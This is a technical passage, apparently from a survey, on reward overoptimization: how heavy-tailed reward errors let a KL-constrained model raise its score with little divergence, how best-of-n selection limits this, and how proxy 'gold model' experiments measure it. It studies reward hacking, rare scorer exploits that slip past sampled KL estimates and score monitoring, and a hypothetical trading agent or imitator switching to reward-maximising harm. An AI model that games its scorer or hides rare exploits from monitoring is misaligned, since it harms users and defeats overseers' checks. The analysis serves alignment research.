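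Suppose the share of scores above t is q(t) = 1/t² for t ≥ 1, which gives a mean of 2, and take c = 10. With t = 1,000, the construction raises the share of scores above 1,000 from one in a million to one in a hundred. Those scores average 2,000, so they add 20 to the mean, bringing it to about 22. The divergence is 0.01 × ln(10,000) ≈ 0.092, minus 0.010 from the second term, or about 0.08 nats. With t = 1,000,000, the share of scores above a million rises from one in a trillion to one in 100,000. The mean is again about 22, but the divergence falls to about 0.00015 nats.

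The density ratio moves in the opposite direction. The extreme answers become 10,000 times as likely as before in the first case and 10 million times as likely in the second. KL divergence averages the logarithm of this ratio under the new distribution. The logarithm grows slowly, and the larger ratio applies to far fewer answers.

The table gives the divergence in nats for four kinds of tail, with c = 10. The mean rises by about 10 or more in every case.

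| Probability of a score above t | t = 1,000 | t = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/t² | 0.08 | 0.00015 |
| e^(−√t) | 0.26 | 0.0099 |
| e^(−t) | 9.9 | 10.0 |
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 5,000 | 5,000,000 |

For the two heavy tails, the same rise in the mean requires less KL divergence as t increases. With an exponential tail, the required divergence levels off at 10 nats, and with a normal tail it grows in proportion to t.

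None of this requires retraining the model. A program could return the base model's first answer 99 times in 100, and the hundredth time draw a million answers and return the one with the highest score. With the 1/t² tail, the highest of a million scores averages about 1,770, so the mean score rises from 2 to about 20, while the divergence is at most 0.13 nats. Ordinary best-of-n with a million candidates has a divergence of 12.8 nats because it returns the highest-scoring answer every time. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a selector of this type, which picks the maximum with a probability that shrinks as 1/ln n. For a heavy-tailed family that includes the e^(−√t) row, the paper shows that the mean selected score grows without limit as n grows, while the mutual information between the selector's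 choice and the scores stays bounded.

### What happens to the true value

Theorem 2 covers light-tailed quantities. If Q is light-tailed, a limit on the divergence also limits the mean, and the mean returns to the base model's as the divergence goes to zero. One way to see why is an inequality that follows from the Gibbs variational principle, which *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states as a lemma. For every positive λ,

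E_P[V] ≤ ( KL(P‖Q) + ln E_Q[e^(λV)] ) / λ

If the tail is light, the expectation on the right is finite for some λ, and the inequality bounds the mean. For a heavy tail, the expectation is infinite for every λ, so there is no bound. Kwa and colleagues instead use the fact that the smallest KL divergence for a given increase in the mean comes from multiplying each probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the value. For the exponential tail in the table, doing this with a divergence of 9.9 nats raises the mean from 1 to about 13.5, the highest mean possible at that divergence.

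*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) gives a more precise upper bound for quantities whose tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's. Their mean can rise by at most σ√(2·KL), where σ is the standard deviation of the matching normal distribution. If the true value is normal with standard deviation 1 and the score has the 1/t² tail, the mean true value can rise by at most 0.41 at 0.08 nats and 0.017 at 0.00015 nats. The mean score rises by 20 in both cases.

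These two theorems are about distributions of numbers, but a language model chooses tokens (words or pieces of words) one after another. Theorem 3 extends the result to language models, assuming that adding a token always has the same result and that the score depends only on the finished text. The construction starts with the base model's distribution over complete texts and multiplies the probability of each text by one of the two factors from Theorem 1, depending on whether its score is above or below t. Texts with the same score keep their relative probabilities, so the divergence between the two distributions of texts equals the divergence between the two distributions of scores. The new distribution determines how likely each next token is after every possible beginning of a text, and a model with exactly those next-token probabilities generates texts from the new distribution.

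Chat answers satisfy both assumptions. An agent that sends emails or browses the web doesn't, since the same action can have different results, and *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, the blog post that preceded the paper, leaves such environments to later work. (The post numbers Theorems 2 and 3 the other way round.)

Corollary 1 shows that if the true value is light-tailed but errors make the score heavy-tailed, there are models whose average score goes to infinity while their divergence goes to zero and their average true value approaches a level no higher than the base model's. This is catastrophic Goodhart, and unlike the threshold results in Theorems 5 and 6, it doesn't require the error to be independent of the true value. The true value of the high-scoring answers can be arbitrarily far below their scores, but these answers are so rare that they hardly change the average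 of a light-tailed true value.

### No gain is not the same as harm

In the worked example, a user of the new model gets the base model's quality. The developer has wasted the effort and has a misleading score, but nobody is worse off by more than a fraction of a standard deviation. This limit on the harm requires the true value to have a light lower tail, meaning that extremely bad answers are sufficiently rare, because the upper tail limits only how far the average can rise. According to the blog post, there are no guarantees if the true value is heavy-tailed, and its average could even go to minus infinity.

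Theorem 1 applies to any heavy-tailed quantity, which may include harm. Suppose an AI agent places trades for a firm, and under the base model the loss per run, in thousands of dollars, has the 1/t² tail. The average loss is $2,000. A second model behaves almost identically, except that one run in 100,000 loses more than $1 billion. Its average loss is $22,000 per run, and its divergence from the base model is 0.00015 nats. A larger c gives a larger average loss, and a larger t brings the divergence back down. So if harm is heavy-tailed, a KL budget puts no limit on expected harm.

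A real firm can lose only a finite amount, which limits how much its average harm can rise. If harm lies between 0 and B, Pinsker's inequality implies that the average can rise by at most B × √(KL/2). For a firm with $10 billion to lose, a divergence of 0.00015 nats allows a rise of up to $87 million per run, which the firm may still find too high.

An optimiser would move towards such a model if the disastrous runs also got very high scores, for example because the score includes the money a gamble brings in but not the debts. In the forum discussion of the result, a reader asked what happens when value and error are both heavy-tailed. One of the post's authors replied that anything could happen, even infinite utility together with an error of negative infinity, because KL divergence hardly restricts the average of a heavy-tailed quantity. The author expected the outcome to depend mostly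 on how good the answers with extremely high errors are, and didn't expect those answers to be good.

Heavy tails aren't necessary for the budget to disappoint. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, describe the attraction of a KL limit: an outcome that is very bad and unlikely under the base model should remain very unlikely. Consider an event that the base model causes once in a billion answers. Raising its probability to 1% costs

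0.01 × ln(0.01 / 0.000000001) + 0.99 × ln(0.99) ≈ 0.15 nats

Raising the probability of a one-in-a-billion event to 1% requires a KL divergence of 0.15 nats. This is less than the 0.19 nats for picking the better of two answers, although best-of-two can at most double the probability of any event. If the event starts at one in a trillion, raising it to 1% requires 0.22 nats. Raising the one-in-a-billion event to 10% requires 1.7 nats, and making it certain requires 20.7. A budget of 2 nats therefore rules out near-certain disaster but allows a one-in-ten chance of it.

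These KL divergences are per answer. Over 1,000 answers, a 1% chance each time adds up to 151 nats, so a budget for the model's whole deployment would be much stricter than one that resets with every answer.

### Theorem 4 and the missing optimum

A budget permits many models, most of which no training process would ever produce. Theorem 4 is about the model that a developer would get from a perfect optimiser. The objective is the average score minus a penalty, E[U] − β × KL, where β sets the strength of the penalty. As Mroueh and many others show, the best distribution, if there is one, gives each output x the probability

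P(x) = Q(x) × e^(U(x)/β) / Z, with Z = E_Q[e^(U/β)]

This exists only if Z is finite. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) identifies Z as the moment generating function of the reward, and notes that Z is finite if the reward has an upper limit. If the score is heavy-tailed, Z is infinite for every β, so the objective has no maximum however strong the penalty is, which is another form of Theorem 1.

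Theorem 4 gives conditions under which light-tailed error is safe. If the score U is the sum of an error X and a true value V, both light-tailed, with V unbounded above and U continuous, then the average true value at the optimum goes to infinity as β goes to zero.

This is correct for normal distributions. The factor e^(U/β) is the product of e^(V/β) and e^(X/β), so if V and X are independent, the optimum shifts V exactly as if V itself were the score. If both have a standard deviation of 1, each has an average of 1/β at the optimum. At β = 0.5, the average score is 4, of which 2 is true value, and the divergence is 4 nats. At β = 0.1, the average true value is 10 and the divergence is 100 nats.

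If the error instead has an exponential distribution with mean 1, which is still light-tailed, its contribution to Z is finite only when β > 1. As the penalty weakens towards β = 1, the average true value rises only to 1, while the average error, β/(β − 1), goes to infinity. At β = 1.01, the average true value is 0.99 and the average error is 101. When β ≤ 1, there is no optimum, because an optimiser can leave the true value unchanged and raise the average error to m at a divergence of m − 1 − ln m, and the penalised objective then grows without limit as m increases.

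The theorem's limit as β goes to zero refers to optimal models that don't exist, so "light-tailed" is too weak a condition. The result does hold for independent V and X if both have tails thinner than every exponential, as normal distributions do. The exponential case is also the borderline that Gui and colleagues found for best-of-n, and their plateau formula gives the same ceiling of 1 for a normally distributed true value.

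The printed proof is circular. It splits the outputs at the median score and notes that the average true value is at least half the average for the lower-scoring outputs plus half the overall average. It then takes the limit of both sides and sets the last term to infinity, but the theorem is supposed to prove that the overall average tends to infinity.

The theorem's wording also leaves out independence, a condition that appears elsewhere in the paper and that the result needs. Let V be standard normal and let X = −2V, so the score is U = −V. Both V and X are light-tailed, V has no upper limit, and U is continuous. The optimum then has an average true value of −1/β, which goes to minus infinity as the penalty weakens. A score that reverses the sign of the true value is an extreme case of dependence, but the theorem as printed includes it.

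Besides dependence, Kwa and colleagues mention two possible reasons why Gao and colleagues saw overoptimization. A better search might find heavy tails in the open reward models that looked light-tailed, or OpenAI's reward models may have had heavy-tailed errors even if the open ones did not. Theorem 1 would then explain the result directly.

### From existence to practice

Theorems 1 and 3 prove that certain models exist. Kwa and colleagues concede that these are just one family of high-performing models and that the outcome depends on how training goes. If the penalty is fixed, they think score and divergence are more likely to both go to infinity, which may allow the true value to rise as well.

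With a fixed cap on the divergence, they are more pessimistic and expect a true value close to the base model's. They imagine an optimiser that can adjust the quality of the answers, how often the model exploits the scorer, and how extreme the exploits are. Suppose the true value is normal with standard deviation 1, the error is independent with the 1/t² tail, and the cap is 1 nat. Exploits with errors above 1,000 in 1% of answers use 0.08 nats. Using the remaining 0.92 nats to improve quality could raise the average true value by 1.36. Using them to make the exploits more extreme, at the same frequency, would multiply the size of the errors by about 10^20, so an optimiser that maximises only the score would favour the errors.

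But an optimiser can select only outputs that it can find. The blog post originally said that it could be impossible to identify one of these pathological models from its outputs, since they would match the base model's nearly all the time. A commenter objected that training has to sample some of the extreme answers to learn them, and that scores large enough to change the model despite being so rare should be trivial to catch as outliers.

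The 1/t² example supports the objection. A training run that samples ten million answers from the base model should see about ten with scores above 1,000, compared with an average of 2. Anyone who looks at the highest scores will notice them. The same run has only a 0.001% chance of seeing a score above a million, so ordinary trial and error is very unlikely to discover the model with a divergence of 0.00015 nats. The commenter made an exception for a model that has worked out what the scorer rewards and produces an extreme answer at the first opportunity. One of the authors accepted the criticism and changed "impossible" to "difficult". The author still worried about future training methods that optimise better and that people can't inspect in this way.

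Monitoring the divergence would help less than monitoring the scores. Developers can't compute the KL divergence of a language model exactly, so they estimate it from samples, often by averaging the difference in log-probability between the two models, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes. In the example with t = 1,000,000, a sample of 1,000 answers has a 99% chance of containing none of the extreme ones, in which case the estimate comes out very slightly below zero.

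A model with a finite context has a highest possible score, so its average score can't become infinite at zero divergence. In the example with t = 1,000, however, discarding every score above 10,000 only lowers the average from 22 to about 20.

An example from the forum shows how badly a KL penalty can work with a finite set of texts. Suppose the base model chooses with equal probability among 1,000,001 sentences: a million ordinary ones with scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and one adversarial sentence that scores 100,000. Picking at random among the sentences that score above 99 returns the adversarial one about once in 10,000 draws. The commenter who proposed the example considered it very tricky, if not impossible, to set a KL penalty that does as well. Keeping the adversarial sentence below 1% of outputs requires a β of at least about 10,800. At that strength, the ordinary sentences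 the model writes have an average score of 50.08, compared with 50 without selection. At β = 5,000, the model writes the adversarial sentence 99.8% of the time. No setting between these two selects usefully among the ordinary sentences.

Bounded scores block the construction more effectively. If every score lies between −1 and 1, the average can rise by at most √(2·KL), as Mroueh notes, which is 0.4 at 0.08 nats. The penalised optimum also exists for every β, and it makes no output more than e^(2/β) times as likely as under the base model. Expected harm can therefore grow by at most that factor, even if harm is heavy-tailed. The factor is about 55 at β = 0.5 but nearly 500 million at β = 0.1, so the guarantee is useful only with a fairly strong penalty. It also applies only to the exact optimum, not to every model within a given KL budget.

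Kwa and colleagues warn that bounding the score can introduce an error of its own. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, and clipping a trading agent's rewards can leave it with no incentive to prefer losing a million dollars to losing a billion. Bounds also don't prevent exploits that are already common. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that a small change can concentrate probability on an exploit close to the base model's normal behavior. If 5% of the base model's answers fool the scorer, raising their share to 25% takes a KL divergence of 0.23 nats. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), models trained against an AI judge showed similar reward hacking with no KL penalty and at all four penalty strengths tried, from 0.001 to 0.1.

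*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives a more hopeful result for the case where the true reward is bounded between −1 and 1. It describes conditions under which a sufficiently capable agent causes a catastrophe by maximising a flawed proxy for outcomes. Under those conditions, constraining the agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and also produces valuable outcomes. However, a KL budget measures the size of the constraint relative to a base model, which may itself be a poor guide to what is safe.

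Cohen and colleagues develop that last problem. A base model only imitates the people whose behavior we trust. Suppose those people never do a certain thing, but the base model gives it a small probability because it can't rule it out. A new model identical to the base model then has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the people.

Cohen and colleagues then consider an idealised imitator that weighs every computable explanation of the behavior it has seen and favors short ones. For each explanation, there is another that makes the same predictions until some unprecedented event happens and predicts reward-maximising behavior from then on. Both fit the past data equally well, so the imitator has to give the second one some weight, with shorter descriptions getting more. An optimiser can wait for such an event and then switch to maximising reward. The resulting divergence over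 the agent's whole remaining life depends on how simple the event and the goal are to describe, and it grows only extremely slowly with more training data. The argument already assumes that utility lies between 0 and 1, so bounding the score doesn't prevent the problem. They say that current systems are too weak to show precisely this failure, but they fine-tuned a language model with a KL penalty towards Mixtral-8x7B, an openly available base model, and found that it exploited the base model's tendency not to rule out simple behaviors. They call the result bad but not catastrophic.

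## Theory of best-of-n: what picking from n samples can and cannot do

Best-of-n can make an answer at most n times as likely as it was under the base model, so its density ratio never exceeds n. This is because it can only return an answer that appears among the n samples. If the base model writes an answer with probability p, the chance that it appears at least once in n independent samples is 1 − (1 − p)^n, which is at most np. The distributions that reach an enormous score at almost no KL divergence make a few answers millions of times as likely as before, which best-of-n could do only with an n in the millions.

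This argument doesn't depend on the score. The limit holds even for a reward model that is wrong about everything, or a selector designed to pick the worst candidate. It also holds for a whole category of answers, such as all those that contain a stolen password.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the exact distribution for the case where every answer has its own score. Let F be the probability that a candidate scores no higher than answer x, and F⁻ the probability that it scores strictly lower. Best-of-n returns x with probability

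Fⁿ − (F⁻)ⁿ

because all n candidates must score no higher than x, and at least one of them must be x itself. For a rare answer at rank u of the score, this makes the density ratio about n·u^(n−1). Only answers near the top of the ranking get close to the full factor of n. With 100 candidates, best-of-n practically never returns an answer of median rank.

The limit on the ratio carries over to averages. If H(x) is the harm an answer does and is never negative, then

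E[H] under best-of-n = Σ P(x)H(x) ≤ n × Σ Q(x)H(x)

so the expected harm is at most n times the base model's. Take the trading agent whose losses average $2,000 per run, with a 1/t² tail. A KL budget put no limit on its expected loss, but with best-of-10 the average loss can't exceed $20,000 per run, whatever the scorer prefers. For many kinds of harm even this is pessimistic. A scorer that always chose the run with the largest loss out of 100 would lose about $17,700 on average, while the bound allows $200,000.

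The same limit applies to good answers. If the base model produces a correct proof once in 10,000 attempts, best-of-1,000 with a perfect scorer returns a correct proof less than 10% of the time.

### Equal divergence, unequal risk

When there are no ties, the KL divergence of best-of-n is the average logarithm of the density ratio n·u^(n−1), where u is the winner's rank:

KL = ln n + (n − 1) × E[ln u] = ln n − (n − 1)/n

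The last step holds because the mean of ln u is −1/n when u is the highest of n uniform ranks. The result is 0.19 nats for two candidates, 3.6 for 100 and 5.9 for 1,000.

Many papers quoted this formula as exact until Beirami and colleagues showed that it is only an upper bound when ties occur, including when the same text is drawn twice. Suppose the base model answers "yes" or "no" with equal probability. Selection can at most return "yes" every time, which gives a divergence of ln 2, or 0.69 nats, however large n is. The formula gives 5.9 nats at n = 1,000. Beirami and colleagues prove that the formula overstates the divergence by at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the most likely answer. With 1,000 candidates, the error stays below 0.01 nats if no answer has a probability above five in a billion. Answers a few paragraphs long will often meet that condition, unlike answers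 to multiple-choice questions.

If the base model writes an answer once in a billion times, best-of-1,000 returns it with a probability below one in a million. Another distribution with the same divergence from the base model, 5.9 nats, can give that answer a probability of about 32%.

The difference lies in how the divergence is spread over the answers. Under best-of-n, the largest possible log-ratio is ln n, and the average is only about 1 nat less, so no answer's log-ratio can be far above the average. The distributions that Kwa and colleagues construct have a tiny average log-ratio but a few huge ratios. The Rényi divergences of order 2 and infinity show this difference because they give large ratios more weight than KL divergence does. The first is the logarithm of the average density ratio under the new distribution, and the second is the logarithm of the largest ratio. The table compares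 best-of-1,000 with the earlier construction that gives one answer in 100,000 a score above a million.

| Divergence (nats) | Best-of-1,000 | Construction with the 1/t² tail |
|---|---|---|
| KL | 5.9 | 0.00015 |
| Rényi, order 2 | 6.2 | 4.6 |
| Rényi, infinite order | 6.9 | 16.1 |

By KL divergence the construction looks some 40,000 times closer to the base model, although it makes certain answers 10 million times as likely.

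In OpenAI's summarisation work, reinforcement learning typically reached a KL divergence of around 10 nats before the true objective began to fall. Best-of-n would need about 60,000 candidates to reach that divergence, but at small divergences it gains more reward per nat. OpenAI was describing this difference in efficiency when it remarked that "not all nats are equal", but the remark is just as true of risk. The fact that best-of-n was safe at a given KL divergence doesn't show that a retrained model is safe at the same divergence.

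The n-fold bound protects against harms much rarer than 1/n but offers little or no protection against more common ones. If 1% of the base model's answers are harmful, the bound for best-of-1,000 is 1,000%, which rules nothing out, and the method may return a harmful answer nearly every time. If a harm occurs once in a million answers, a pool of a million contains at least one case 63% of the time. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) works out when the scorer will choose such cases. If some bad answers score above anything an acceptable answer can reach, the probability that best-of-n returns a bad one tends to 1 as n grows. The same can happen without a hard ceiling on acceptable answers' scores, when the scorer's errors have normal-type tails and spread more widely among the bad answers.

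### How fast the top score grows

The tail of the score distribution determines how large the highest of n scores is likely to be. For normal scores with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the expected maximum is at most √(2 ln n) and approaches that value for large n. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses this classical result to bound what any selection strategy can achieve. For a stretched exponential, where the probability of a score above t is e^(−t^θ) with θ below 1, the maximum grows like (ln n)^(1/θ). For a power law, where that probability is 1/t^a, it grows like n^(1/a), because about one answer in n scores above n^(1/a).

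| Tail of the score | n = 1 | n = 100 | n = 1,000 | n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0 | 2.5 | 3.2 | 4.9 |
| Stretched exponential, e^(−√t) | 2 | 28.5 | 57.7 | 209 |
| Power law, 1/t² | 2 | 17.7 | 56.1 | 1,772 |

The two heavy-tailed rows start from the same average and are about equal again near n = 1,000. Between those points the stretched exponential gives higher scores, so someone who tested 100 candidates would probably think it the more dangerous tail. By a million candidates, the power law gives scores eight times as high as the stretched exponential's.

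Zhang and colleagues prove a bound for best-of-n that covers the first two rows. They assume that the score's tail is no heavier than a stretched exponential with exponent θ > 0. By bounding the Rényi divergence of best-of-n, which is roughly ln n for large n, they show that the average score can rise by at most a multiple of (ln n)^(1/θ). They conclude that best-of-n avoids the severe failure that a KL penalty allows, in which the score grows without limit while the divergence stays within a fixed bound.

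This theorem doesn't cover power laws, because 1/t^a eventually exceeds every stretched exponential. The n-fold limit still applies if scores are never negative and have a finite average. Best-of-n can then multiply that average by at most n, so an unlimited score at a fixed n is impossible. But this limit allows much faster growth than the theorem does. With the 1/t² tail, quadrupling the number of candidates doubles the top score.

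These bounds apply to the proxy score and don't guarantee that the chosen answer is good. If the error has the e^(−√t) tail and is independent of a bounded true value, best-of-n still ends in catastrophic Goodhart, with the score going to infinity as n grows. Best-of-n does avoid the version that requires almost no divergence, because its divergence must also go to infinity, and the developer has to generate every candidate.

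### Coverage and the average error

A developer is more likely to know a reward model's average error than the shape of its tail. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, ask how well best-of-n can do given only the reward model's mean squared error ε² on the base model's answers. They assume that both scores and true values lie between 0 and some maximum R. They measure success by regret, which is how far the chosen answer's expected true value falls below that of a better model's answer.

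How hard it is to match the better model depends on coverage. The coverage coefficient C is the density ratio of the better model to the base model, averaged over the better model's answers. For example, if the better model writes only the best 1% of the base model's answers, each of those is 100 times as likely as under the base model, so C is 100. A large C means poor coverage. For any selection algorithm, there is a problem on which the regret is at least a quarter of √(C·ε²).

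For best-of-n, Huang and colleagues prove that, once n is large enough relative to C, the regret is at most a constant times

R·C·ln(R/ε)/n + √(n·ε²)

The first term falls as n grows, because a larger pool is more likely to contain an answer as good as the better model's. The second term accounts for the loss caused by errors in the score. If w is the density ratio and X is the error, the average size of the error after selection is the base model's average of w·|X|. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most the square root of the product of the base model's averages of w² and X². The average of w² is at most n, which gives √(n·ε²).

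With R = 1, C = 100 and ε = 0.001, and leaving out the unknown constant, the bound is 0.72 at n = 1,000, 0.17 at 10,000 and 0.32 at 100,000. It is lowest at an n of around 12,000. The unavoidable regret is only 0.0025, and better proofs can't close all of the gap. Huang and colleagues show that on some problems the regret of best-of-n is of order ε^(2/3) or more at every n, while the unavoidable regret shrinks in proportion to ε. A different algorithm in the same paper achieves the unavoidable regret.

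They also prove a matching lower bound for the second term, showing that the regret can be as large as √(n·ε²), up to logarithmic factors. For example, suppose one answer in n is worth √n·ε less than all the others, but the reward model rates it slightly above them. The mean squared error is then about ε². The n samples include such an answer 63% of the time, and best-of-n then always picks it, so the average loss is 0.63·√(n·ε²). With ε = 0.001 and n = 10,000, one answer in 10,000 is worth 0.1 less than the rest, and the average loss is 0.063.

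The trap in this example depends on n. In the theorem, too, the bad problem is chosen after n is fixed. The square-root law therefore describes the worst regret that a given mean squared error permits at each n. It doesn't imply that a given system's regret keeps growing as √n. With bounded values it can't, and under independent normal noise the true value rises at every n. But a developer who knows only the mean squared error can't rule out the worst case.

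Best-of-n has a better guarantee when the better model's density ratio has a modest maximum as well as a modest average. In the example of the best 1%, every ratio is 100, and a second theorem gives a regret of about 0.03 with 700 candidates. The ratios are also equal when answers are simply right or wrong, because a model that writes only the right ones raises the probability of each by the same factor. A tuned best-of-n is then close to the best that any algorithm can do. A better model could instead copy the base model 99% of the time and otherwise give one brilliant answer that the base model writes once in a million attempts. Its average ratio is still about 100, but its largest is 10,000, and most pools of 700 would not contain the brilliant answer.

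### How many times the curve can turn

A theorem by Khalaf and colleagues would make it easy to tell whether a search will find the best n when it lies somewhere in the middle. According to the theorem, for any bounded true value, the expected value of the best-of-n answer either moves in one direction as n grows or changes direction exactly once. It can therefore rise steadily, fall steadily, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise, the last of which they call "reward grokking".

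The title "Inevitability of Reward Hacking" overstates the theorem, which restricts the shape of any decline but doesn't show that one must occur. Steady improvement is one of the four shapes the theorem allows, and it is what happens under independent normal noise.

The statement itself is also too broad. Suppose an answer is worth 1 if its score ranks between 0.5 and 0.9, or above 0.9999, and 0 otherwise. The expected value of the best-of-n answer is

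V(n) = 0.9ⁿ − 0.5ⁿ + 1 − 0.9999ⁿ

The value is 0.40 for one candidate, 0.60 for three, 0.01 for 50 and 0.63 for 10,000. The curve rises, falls and rises again, although the true value is bounded. Someone who stopped at the first decline would choose three candidates and not find that 100,000 would bring the value to nearly 1.

The proof misapplies a theorem by Samuel Karlin that averaging a fixed function over a suitable family of distributions can't produce more sign changes than the function has. Khalaf and colleagues apply it to the true value multiplied by a factor that depends on n, so the function isn't fixed. Gui and colleagues avoid this problem when they limit the number of turning points of V(n). They apply an argument related to Descartes' rule of signs to the changes in the calibration curve, which don't depend on n. In the counterexample, the calibration curve goes up at rank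 0.5, down at 0.9 and up again at 0.9999, so their limit allows V(n) to turn twice. The single-turn claim is correct whenever the calibration curve turns at most once.

Khalaf and colleagues also give a test for telling the four shapes apart, based on whether true value is rising or falling at the lowest and highest scores, but it can also mislead. If true value rises from 0 to 1 over the lowest tenth of the ranks and then falls steadily back to 0, the test predicts an initial improvement, but the expected value drops from 0.50 with one candidate to 0.37 with two. The improvement never appears because the peak is at an n below 1, and best-of-n needs at least one candidate.

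Even when there is a single peak, its position can be extremely sensitive to the scorer. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) considers right and wrong answers whose scores both follow normal distributions, with a higher mean for the right ones (μ_c against μ_w) but a wider spread for the wrong ones (σ_w against σ_c). Best-of-n first improves and then declines. The highest wrong score catches up with the highest right one at roughly

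n* = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²) )

If the means differ by 1 and the right answers' scores have a standard deviation of 1, the predicted turning point n* is about 7 when the wrong answers' scores have a standard deviation of 1.5, about 3,000 at 1.25 and about 270,000 at 1.2. A small error in estimating the spread of the wrong answers' scores can therefore change n* by orders of magnitude. The formula also puts n* too low, because it relies on the √(2 ln n) approximation, which is an overestimate. Using the normal tail itself raises the middle figure from 3,000 to about 30,000. It is safer to test the actual system at the intended n than to trust the formula.

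### Winning comparisons while losing on average

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, judge best-of-n more favourably than Huang and colleagues, whose paper Block also co-wrote. They replace expected true value with the win rate, the probability that the chosen answer is truly better than a fresh answer from the base model, counting ties as half. They also change the measure of the reward model's error to d, the rate at which its ranking of two answers from the base model differs from the true one.

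Their upper bound on the shortfall in win rate again has two parts. The first is the share of the better model's answers that a pool of n is too small to reproduce. The second is n·d·ln(1/d), up to a constant, and comes from the density ratio. Best-of-n makes no answer more than n times as likely, so it can't raise the rate of misjudged comparisons by more than a factor of n. They also prove a lower bound for every algorithm that works by sampling and scoring, which matches the upper bound up to a logarithmic factor. No such algorithm can therefore do substantially better in the worst case than best-of-n with the right n.

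The favourable verdict holds only for the "right n", and Sriraman and Block say that too many candidates still cause reward hacking. The guarantee is also empty for many realistic scorers. One of the simulated scorers that failed for Gui and colleagues ranked pairs correctly 83% of the time. With a disagreement rate of 17%, n·d is greater than 1 from six candidates onwards, which guarantees nothing because a win rate can never fall short by more than 1. Best-of-n may be optimal here only in the sense that no other method has a useful worst-case guarantee either.

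An example shows why the two objectives conflict. Suppose the values of ordinary answers are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the reward model ranks these answers perfectly. One answer in 1,000 is a disaster worth −1,000, and the reward model ranks it above every ordinary answer. The reward model still ranks only 0.2% of pairs incorrectly.

| Candidates | Win rate | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|
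| 1 | 50% | −0.5 |
| 10 | 90% | −9.1 |
| 1,000 | 37% | −632 |

With ten candidates, the user prefers the chosen answer to an ordinary one nine times out of ten, but the expected value has become about 18 times worse. In the win rate, a disaster counts as one lost comparison, the same as a slightly dull answer. According to Sriraman and Block, the papers disagree because the earlier lower bounds relied on rare outputs with very large differences in value, which hardly affect a win rate. They prove that a small disagreement rate does not limit the loss in expected value. Their proof makes the loss arbitrarily large by scaling up the reward, but the table shows that the problem doesn't depend on this scaling.

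One argument for the win rate is that people usually supply comparisons, so nobody observes a numerical true value. Another is that multiplying every score by ten changes the squared error but not the answer that best-of-n picks. These are good arguments for chat replies or summaries, where a bad answer wastes a minute, but poor ones for an agent that can lose a firm's money, because the firm cares about the size of the rare loss. For answers that are simply right or wrong, the two objectives agree up to a constant factor, so the choice between them doesn't matter.

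## Experiments in which a second model stands in for the truth

To plot true value against the number of candidates, an experimenter has to know each candidate's true value. Human judges could provide it, but this gets expensive because the effects are small and a single curve needs measurements at many pool sizes. In 2022, Gao and colleagues avoided the expense by using a large reward model in place of human judges.

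### A gold model in place of people

Gao and colleagues used a "gold" model with 6 billion parameters from InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI project that trained language models with human feedback. A GPT-3 model wrote pairs of answers to a wide range of instructions, and the gold model scored both answers in each pair. The answer with the higher gold score always counted as the preferred one. Gao and colleagues kept a tenth of the 100,000 comparisons for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then selected answers by a proxy's score and checked the gold scores of the selected answers. Within the experiment, the gold score is the true value V by definition. It is scaled so that unselected answers have an average of 0 and a variance of 1.

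Experimenters usually make the gold model much larger than the proxies because, as *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains, human preferences are too complex for a finite network to capture, and a small proxy has similar difficulty imitating a large gold model.

We can estimate a whole best-of-n curve from one large pool of N answers. If we rank the answers by proxy score, the answer in place k from the bottom has the highest proxy score in a random subset of size n with probability C(k − 1, n − 1)/C(N, n), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. As OpenAI explains, weighting the gold scores by these probabilities and adding them up gives the average gold score of the selected answer over all possible subsets of size n.

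### The fitted curves

Gao and colleagues tried out various formulas and settled on two, both in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence from the base model:

- best-of-n: V = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: V = d(α − β ln d)

Each method has its own α and β, which also depend on the proxy. In the best-of-n formula, α is the initial slope and β sets how strongly the curve bends down. The true value peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to the base model's level at d = α/β. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and bends more gently. Its slope is infinite at d = 0, and the paper gives this as a reason to doubt that the formula holds for very small divergences.

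With made-up coefficients of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the best-of-n formula peaks at d = 2.5, or about 1,400 candidates, where the chosen answer has a value of 1.25. The value is 0.94 with either 12 candidates or 3.5 million. It falls below the value with no selection only beyond about 200 billion candidates. Because d grows so slowly with n, going far past the best n lowers the value fairly little.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, and the formula predicted the new gold scores well. This is better evidence than a good fit to old data, but the extrapolation is modest in terms of d, which rises only from 2.4 to 3.2 when n increases 60-fold. They also fitted the formula for reinforcement learning to the low-divergence part of the curve and predicted the rest, but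 they had already seen the rest when they chose that formula.

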